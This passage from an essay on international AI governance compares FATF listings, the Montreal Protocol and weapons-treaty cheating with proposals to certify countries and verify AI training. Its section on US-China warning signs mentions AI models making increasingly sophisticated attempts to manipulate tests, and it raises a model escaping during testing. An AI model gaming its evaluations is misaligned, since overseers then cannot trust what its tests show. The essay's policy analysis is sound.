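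Politics accounts for much of the rest. The Taliban have restricted house-to-house vaccination in Afghanistan, and militants in Pakistan have killed vaccinators. The CIA made matters worse in 2011 by using a fake vaccination drive in its search for Osama bin Laden. Afghan officials blame this year's increase on refugees returning from Pakistan, according to Xinhua's *Afghanistan registers 6 new polio cases* (2026). Eight of Pakistan's first ten cases this year were in one province, Khyber Pakhtunkhwa (Xinhua, *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026*, 2026). Pakistan's government planned to vaccinate more than 45 million children nationwide in December, but a campaign that misses a few districts can leave the virus circulating.

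Donors are also becoming less willing or less able to fund the polio eradication programme. Its budget fell by 30% in 2026, and the programme is $1.7 billion short of what it needs up to 2029, according to Reuters' *Ending polio still possible, health officials say, as funding cut by 30%*.

Outside money and staff can therefore fix a weak link when its government wants the same result and lets the staff in. No country hoped to gain from having smallpox, but a government might well hope to gain from racing to build AI.

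### Money laundering

Some jurisdictions profit from dirty money, and the main tool against them is to put them on a list. The Group of Seven (G7) rich democracies set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Its 40 recommendations cover matters such as identifying bank customers and reporting suspicious payments. More than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them, although they are not a treaty.

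In the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), assessors from other countries examine a jurisdiction's laws and whether it enforces them. A jurisdiction that does badly usually has about a year to improve before FATF considers putting it on the "grey list", which comes with a plan of what it must fix. The worst cases go on a "black list", and FATF calls on other countries to take measures against them. FATF decides by consensus, which AML Intelligence says doesn't require unanimity, so one friendly government can't necessarily protect a country the way India's friends can in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

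Banks can keep serving customers in a grey-listed country, but they usually have to check those customers more carefully, and they risk a large fine if they miss something. When a small country brings in little business, closing the accounts, which banks call de-risking, may be cheaper than checking them. Thousands of companies therefore apply the pressure out of self-interest, without any government having to volunteer to punish anyone.

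Grey-listing can have a large effect on money flows. Kida and Paetzold estimated in a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund that it reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. In a 2016 study of international bank messages, Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a smaller effect: grey-listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments from abroad but sent about as many as before. The two studies measured different things, and the effect of listing is hard to isolate because countries are often listed when their institutions are already in trouble.

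Governments behave as if being on the Financial Action Task Force's grey list matters. Pakistan was on the list from 2018 to 2022 and had to complete 34 tasks to get off it. During that time its courts convicted Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism. He had lived fairly openly for years. Pakistan had pardoned A. Q. Khan and outlasted American sanctions, but it was more responsive to a threat to its banking links.

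*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) reports that 76% of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, but adds that it is hard to tell how much money laundering this has prevented. A country can pass every recommended law and still rarely prosecute anyone. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, 2026) reports that institutions spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on compliance, while recorded confiscations remain small and the preventive effect "goes unmeasured". The UN estimates that criminals launder 2% to 5% of world GDP each year (cited in Corporate Compliance Insights), but that range is too wide to show a trend.

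Critics also object to which countries are listed. A writer quoted by Coda Story points out that most dirty money passes through the largest and richest countries, while the rankings tend to single out small and fairly poor ones. Fatima Busra Alsancak, a former Turkish delegate to FATF, calls the organization "both a technical and a political body" in RUSI's *Global AML Summit Shows Shifting Geopolitical Landscape*. An AI regime with the same bias would put the most pressure on countries that couldn't build a frontier model.

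### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone shielding the earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs were then common in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. Negotiators worried that factories would move to countries that didn't sign, so the protocol required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members later stopped importing products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators, from non-members.

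Each new member made staying out more expensive, because non-members lost another supplier and another customer. Developing countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1991, a fund to help them pay for substitutes. China joined that year and India the next. In 2009 the treaty became the first in UN history that every member state had ratified. Countries have phased out about 99% of the substances it controls.

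But universal membership did not stop cheating. Members were supposed to end almost all production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, by 2010. In May 2018, Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, since 2012. The following year, Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40% to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. By then, investigators from a campaign group had found Chinese foam makers who admitted using the banned gas because it was cheaper.

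China's government cracked down, and by 2019 emissions from the east of the country had returned to roughly their earlier level. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes a year between 2018 and 2019. The scientists never located the rest of the increase, partly because monitoring stations cover only some regions.

The world could tolerate a five-year delay in noticing the emissions. Barrett classes ozone protection as a matter of total effort, according to AI Impacts, so no single country's failure is decisive. The extra 13,000 tonnes was only about 4% of what the world had emitted each year in the late 1980s, and it probably delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly. The gas also drifted to instruments in other countries, which could detect it without China's permission, whereas training an AI model leaves no comparable trace in the air.

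### Certifying countries for AI

Trager and colleagues propose a regime for AI that combines FATF's assessments with trade restrictions like those of the Montreal Protocol. An International AI Organization would certify countries, not companies. To qualify, a country would need adequate laws and a regulator able to enforce them. In one version it would have to license:

- the development and use of frontier models above a threshold such as 10^24 FLOP;
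- companies that train models with more than a certain amount of computing power;
- data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, which would have to refuse unlicensed customers.

Certified countries would refuse to import products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries chips. They might also have to put these restrictions into law to keep their own certificates. Normally a government has to find the political will to punish a violator, and would rather leave that to others. This design would make the punishment automatic, and governments would need to act together to stop it. But Trager and colleagues warn that if a major market left, others might follow and the arrangement could collapse.

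The organization could inspect companies on behalf of small countries that can't afford a regulator. In countries with leading developers, national regulators would inspect them instead, to keep trade secrets from foreign inspectors.

The closest precedents are in transport. Ports can detain ships from countries that neglect international standards, and the United States can bar a country's airlines if its government doesn't supervise them properly. Civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019 despite an enormous increase in passengers, though much of the decline was due to better aircraft. When an audit found a serious safety problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, other countries sent experts to help fix it.

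The restrictions on chips look more practical than the ban on imports. A customs officer can inspect a box of processors but can't tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a car part. The Montreal Protocol's members considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that it wasn't feasible. Much of what an AI model helps to produce likewise doesn't contain the model.

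*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) suggests making a country's access to advanced chips depend on its oversight of computing, much as access to American banks depends on meeting FATF's standards.

### A pact without trust

Shlomit Wagman, who chaired FATF's risk group, argued in *Fortune* that financial regulation is a better model for governing AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies build AI on infrastructure spread around the world (*I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, May 2026). She wanted countries that complied to get market access and those that didn't to face rising costs. She thought a deal between the United States and China would be essential but not enough without a wider coalition, such as the G20.

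In her September article, *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) describes a deal the two countries could make. She thinks they could agree that neither wants to lose control of an AI system or see one enable a biological catastrophe, though she doesn't expect them to agree on values, privacy or military uses. They would agree in advance on warning signs that dangerous abilities were approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, rather than negotiate a permanent limit on the pace of development. If those signs appeared, both would slow or pause specified kinds of work before anyone reached those abilities.

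Possible warning signs include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate tests, and unusual jumps in computing power use. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. The aim is to make cheating so easy to detect and so harmful to the cheater that complying is the better strategy.

Some simple algebra shows what that requires. Let *g* be the gain from cheating, *L* the loss a government suffers when the other side catches it, *d* the chance of catching a cheat, and *e* the chance of wrongly accusing a government that complies. A cheat can expect *g* − *dL*, while a government that complies can expect −*eL*. Complying is better if

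(*d* − *e*) × *L* > *g*

If cheating is worth 10, and inspectors catch 60% of cheats and wrongly accuse 10% of honest governments, the penalty must be more than 20 to deter cheating. If they catch only 30% of cheats, it must be more than 50. Better detection therefore allows much smaller penalties to be sufficient. But if a government expects secret work to give it permanent supremacy, the gain from cheating is enormous, and no penalty the other side can realistically impose may be enough.

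Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue more optimistically that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. Their argument is most plausible if both governments believe that whoever wins the race would probably lose control of the result.

### Countries that need neither the market nor the technology

North Korea is the obvious test of a regime based on market access. It has been on FATF's black list for more than a decade and has found other ways to get money. The FBI blamed it for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from one exchange in February 2025. Certification would probably influence its government as little as the black list has. Chip controls could still keep it from training frontier models, but they wouldn't stop it from stealing a model or downloading an open-weight one.

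China and the United States are harder cases. Both have huge domestic markets, and China makes enough of its own chips to train dangerous models, though not as many as it wants. If China lost its certificate, its developers would lose foreign customers but could keep working. If the United States stayed out, the regime would lose its main chip designer and one of its largest markets. Trager and colleagues also limit their proposal to civilian AI, so a military laboratory could continue its work even in a fully certified country.

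Wagman's pact would start with the United States and China. It relies more on their fear of a catastrophe than on their need for each other's goods, so it suits powerful holdouts better than certification does. But to punish cheating, Washington would have to use tools such as tariffs and export controls, which will hurt China less as it becomes more self-sufficient. A leader who believed their own country's system was safe would also have little fear of a catastrophe, and so less reason to comply. The pact would do nothing directly about a third country, so Wagman also wants the wider coalition.

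### Acting before the harm

FATF and the Montreal Protocol could work even when violations were corrected years after they began, because each illegal payment or tonne of gas did limited damage. The Responsible AI Institute's *The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is a model for the G7* notes criticism that FATF responds slowly to new methods of financial crime. An AI regime that assessed each country every few years would lag even further behind the technology it oversees, since the best open-weight models can be only months behind the frontier.

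Trager and colleagues' licences would apply before a company trained a large model, so they could prevent harm where the regulator did its job. The import ban would affect developers in uncertified countries only when they tried to export something, which would be too late if a system escaped during testing. Refusing to supply chips would work earlier, but only against a country that didn't already have enough of them.

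Wagman's warning signs are meant to trigger action in time, and her proposal takes this problem more seriously than the other does. As with the red line in MAIM, it is hard to decide when a gradual change has become a warning, and both governments would have reasons to wait a little longer. OpenAI's staff had two early warnings before the attack on Hugging Face, and neither stopped it. A pact would need to specify in advance which measurement requires which pause, and give outsiders enough access to check it. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* considers even an agreement on red lines, with no limits on development, too ambitious for the next phase of the US-China talks.

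## Whether a universal regime would be free of weak links

The Montreal Protocol shows that a treaty can achieve universal membership. To have no weak links, a treaty against dangerous AI would also need universal compliance, meaning that every government, company and laboratory obeys the rules. It would need universal enforcement too, meaning that somebody can stop a violation anywhere in time, even one by a great power.

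Meeting the weakest-link objection requires compliance and enforcement. If one reckless developer can cause a catastrophe, it can do so whether or not its government has joined the regime. A secret laboratory in a member country could be more dangerous than an open one outside the regime, because the other members might be less watchful.

### Members that cheated

Governments have broken treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons while belonging to them.

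| Member and treaty | What it hid | Time before exposure | What exposed it | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, Biological Weapons Convention (in force 1975) | A huge biological weapons programme | 4 years to strong suspicion, 17 to an admission | An anthrax leak and a defector | The Soviet collapse and Western pressure, if it has fully stopped |
| Iraq, Non-Proliferation Treaty (joined 1969) | Uranium enrichment for a bomb | About 10 years | Inspections after the 1991 Gulf War | Defeat in that war |
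| Syria, Chemical Weapons Convention (joined 2013) | Part of its chemical arsenal, which it kept using | Months | Attacks with many witnesses | The fall of its government in 2024 |
| Iran, Non-Proliferation Treaty (joined 1970) | Enrichment and other nuclear work | About 17 years | An exile group, in 2002 | Nothing permanently |

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to write it and then expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it until Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation in 1992 and ordered the work to end. Foreign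 inspectors have never entered Russia's main military biological sites, and the US government says Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

Inspectors in Iraq checked only what the country had declared. They visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre about twice a year, counted the fuel there and found none missing. Meanwhile, Iraq was working on enrichment in other buildings, some of them at the same site. After a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN gave inspectors the power to look almost anywhere. The IAEA later wrote an Additional Protocol that gives its inspectors wider access, but each country has to accept it separately.

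In Syria, other governments noticed the cheating quickly but failed to stop it. After a sarin attack near Damascus, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Within a year its forces were dropping chlorine on towns. They used sarin again in 2017, killing more than 80 people in Khan Shaykhun. When investigators blamed the government, Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. Western missile strikes in 2017 and 2018 did not end the violations either, and the treaty's members waited until 2021 to suspend Syria's voting rights.

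These countries are a small fraction of the more than 180 in each treaty, and the treaties did constrain some of them. Iraq never built a bomb, and Syria lost most of its declared arsenal. But these are only the known violators, and others may have gone undetected.

### Iran

Iran says its nuclear programme is peaceful. The IAEA and Western governments say Iran had an organized weapons programme until 2003 (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). A 2015 deal limited Iran's enrichment and allowed close inspection, but the United States left it in 2018. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021.

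On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

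After the 2025 attacks, inspectors visited each of Iran's undamaged nuclear sites at least once (PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Since then, inspectors have visited only the Bushehr power station, in June and September.

The biggest worry is the uranium Iran had already enriched. The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to up to 60% when the bombing started. Weapons grade is about 90%, and Liechtenstein notes that getting there from 60% is a short technical step. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said the stockpile could be enough for up to ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month, but they haven't been able to verify it for nearly a year and a half. In November Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not proceed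 while the American president was threatening further attacks.

The official procedures have moved much more slowly than the military strikes. In September 2026, 15 months after the board's finding, the European Union was still urging the board to report Iran to the Security Council (*EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)*, 2026). UN sanctions had returned a year earlier through a separate process.

Iran is still a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty but may leave soon. Its members of parliament have been debating whether to withdraw (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026)). Press TV's *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from Iranian state media, attributes growing calls to reconsider membership to the attacks. In late November the head of the parliament's national security committee said parliament could quickly pass an exit law once the leadership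 decided, according to the Russian newspaper Парламентская газета's *Fars* (2026).

The attacks destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, so they probably delayed any bomb. They also ended most of the inspections that could have shown whether Iran was building one, and they may turn Iran from a member that broke the rules into a holdout. The Security Council had not authorized the attacks, and one of the attackers, Israel, has never joined the treaty.

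### What inspectors of AI would have to check

The most thorough account of how governments could check one another's AI work is Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024). They assume that the cheater is a well-funded and skilled government, and discuss three tasks: finding the chips, checking what known chips are doing, and checking that a model submitted for testing is the one its developer really uses.

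Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for data centres. Large data centres are easy to find, but a government might hide one or train a model across many smaller sites. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately, if countries let them in. A less intrusive method is for each chip to prove its location by answering signals from servers around the world. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 km from the server. But a government that extracted the chip's secret key could fake the reply from somewhere else.

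Knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. The owner of a data centre could log every job, and inspectors could rerun a sample of those jobs on computers that both sides trust, to show that too little time is left over for a forbidden training run. The log would have to be nearly complete. A run of 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's treaty, takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s at 40% utilization. A data centre with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a month, so its owner would have to account for more than 90% of them to rule out such a run. If the run were spread over a year, 1% of unexplained time would be enough to hide it.

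Hardware could simplify the problem. Inspectors could let groups of, say, 128 chips communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside. Text passes easily through a slow connection, so the chips could still answer users' questions, but the groups couldn't efficiently exchange the much larger amounts of data needed to train a big model together. Another idea is a secure processor beside each chip that records what is in the chip's memory, inside a casing that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

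Small training runs are hard to detect, and research on better algorithms is harder still, because much of it needs only people and modest computers. Interviews and whistleblower protections may work better here than any monitoring device, just as a defector did more than satellites to expose the Soviet biological weapons programme.

Model testing has a different weakness. Even if inspectors are certain they have the right model, nobody yet has reliable tests for many of the properties that matter, so a government could comply with every rule and still build something dangerous.

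Scher and Thiergart conclude that verification is probably feasible, even at short notice, if governments want it badly enough and the countries being monitored take part. Most of the technical methods need years of development, but physical access can often substitute for them. Their work covers detection but not enforcement, which is where the effort to control Syria's weapons failed.

A secret AI project could also finish too quickly for inspectors to find it. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance each year of discovering a secret project. A weapons programme that takes ten years has only a 3% chance of finishing unnoticed (0.7¹⁰), while a month-long training run has a 97% chance. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, since building a superintelligence would presumably take many runs and a lot of research, and hiding the chips takes time too. But inspectors would still need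 to be far better at finding AI projects than they were at finding Iraq's calutrons, the machines it built to enrich uranium.

### Watching everyone

If a few people with ordinary equipment could cause a catastrophe, monitoring data centres would not be enough. Bostrom imagines a system that might be enough, which he calls the "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police.

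He calculates that at about $140 a person each year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. At that rate, covering today's population would cost about $1.2 trillion a year. He thinks this might even save money by reducing ordinary crime.

False accusations are a more serious objection than the price. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would be at least 8,300 people today. If the system caught all of them but also wrongly accused one innocent person in 10,000, it would accuse about 830,000 innocent people, or 100 for every real plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might accept imprisoning 100 innocent people for every plotter after terrorists had destroyed a few cities.

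Bostrom admits that he says "almost nothing" about the downsides because they are already well known, and he does not judge whether the scenario would be desirable overall. He briefly mentions that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, let an intolerant majority impose its views, and make people afraid to say anything unusual. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve any use of the recordings, but leaves open how well this would work in practice.

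The scenario also leaves governments unchecked, because a state that watches all its citizens can stop a terrorist, but its own weapons laboratories are under no such control. Bostrom thinks stronger domestic surveillance could as easily worsen conflict between states as reduce it. He therefore adds a global authority able to compel governments, possibly with nuclear weapons of its own. This authority would also need capable AI to analyse all the recordings, so it would have to solve the same control problem that it is meant to stop others from getting wrong.

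A treaty on AI could be much less intrusive than this. If only huge data centres can produce a dangerous system, inspectors can watch those and leave everyone else alone. But as algorithms improve, building such a system may take less computing power, and a regime that began by inspecting a few hundred buildings might have to either inspect many more or miss some dangerous systems.

### Power, war and delay

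Any body strong enough to enforce universal rules would be tempting to control. At present, if one government adopts a terrible policy, people can compare the results with those in other countries, and some can leave. Bostrom warns that an ideology or special interest that captured a world government might never allow anyone to try an alternative. An AI regime with narrower powers could create the same danger. If it let one approved project develop superintelligence and stopped all the others, whoever controlled that project could become more powerful than any government today.

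Enforcement can also start a war over a weapons programme that doesn't exist. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq, claiming that it was hiding weapons of mass destruction again. The war killed more than 100,000 people. Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, and UN inspectors there in the months before the invasion had found no evidence that the programme had restarted. Iraq's earlier success at hiding a real programme made the false claim easier to believe.

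Force is also much less useful against powerful states. Nobody proposed invading the Soviet Union over its anthrax weapons program, and the United States and China would be just as hard to punish over AI. A universal regime would therefore be hardest to enforce in the countries where the danger was greatest, unless both governments wanted it to work.

Waiting for everyone to agree can keep a treaty from taking effect for decades. The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but can't take effect until 44 named countries ratify it. The United States, China, India and several others still haven't, and any one of them can block it. Bostrom notes that by the time one reluctant country is ready to join an agreement, another may have changed its mind. Governments still got much of the test ban's benefit by acting before the rules were universal. North Korea was the only country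 known to have carried out a nuclear explosion between 2001 and 2025, and the monitoring network that the treaty's supporters had built recorded each of its tests.

### Whether imperfect universal rules are enough

Supporters of universal rules can accept nearly all of this and still think such rules are better than the alternative. A developer that has to hide can't buy chips openly, recruit freely or publish its results to get help from others, and it must keep its sites small and its staff quiet. A thousand hidden chips are much less dangerous than several companies racing with a million each. Cheating is also riskier when every neighbouring government is looking for it, whereas a developer in a country outside the treaty may be doing nothing illegal.

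Supporters of a universal regime also argue that people can recover from most tyranny, war and loss of freedom, terrible as these are, but not from extinction. Bostrom writes that some added risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for a general ability to prevent such disasters. He also thinks that if governments would otherwise build a worse system in a panic, designing one carefully in calm times might make totalitarianism less likely.

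The size of the stakes doesn't settle the matter by itself. Let *r* be the amount by which a regime lowers the chance of extinction, *t* the amount by which it raises the chance of permanent tyranny, and *k* how bad such a tyranny would be compared with extinction. Leaving aside the other costs, the regime is worthwhile if

*r* > *k* × *t*

Suppose permanent tyranny is half as bad as extinction and the regime makes tyranny 4 percentage points more likely. The regime is then worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 2 points. If that chance is 20% without the regime, removing half of the danger is easily enough. But if secret projects carry on and the great powers exempt themselves, so that the regime removes only a twentieth of the danger, the chance falls by just 1 point, which is too little. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1% would reject even a regime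 that eliminated it, given the same assumptions about tyranny.

The argument from extinction is therefore strongest for a regime that works well, and whether this one would is in dispute. Anyone who defends leaky universal rules because they make a catastrophe less likely has accepted the main argument for partial rules. MIRI can reply that a hidden laboratory in a member country is a smaller leak than a whole country racing in the open. That is probably true of most countries, but it is much less clear for the United States or China, either of which could sign the treaty and then hide a project larger than anything most holdouts could build.
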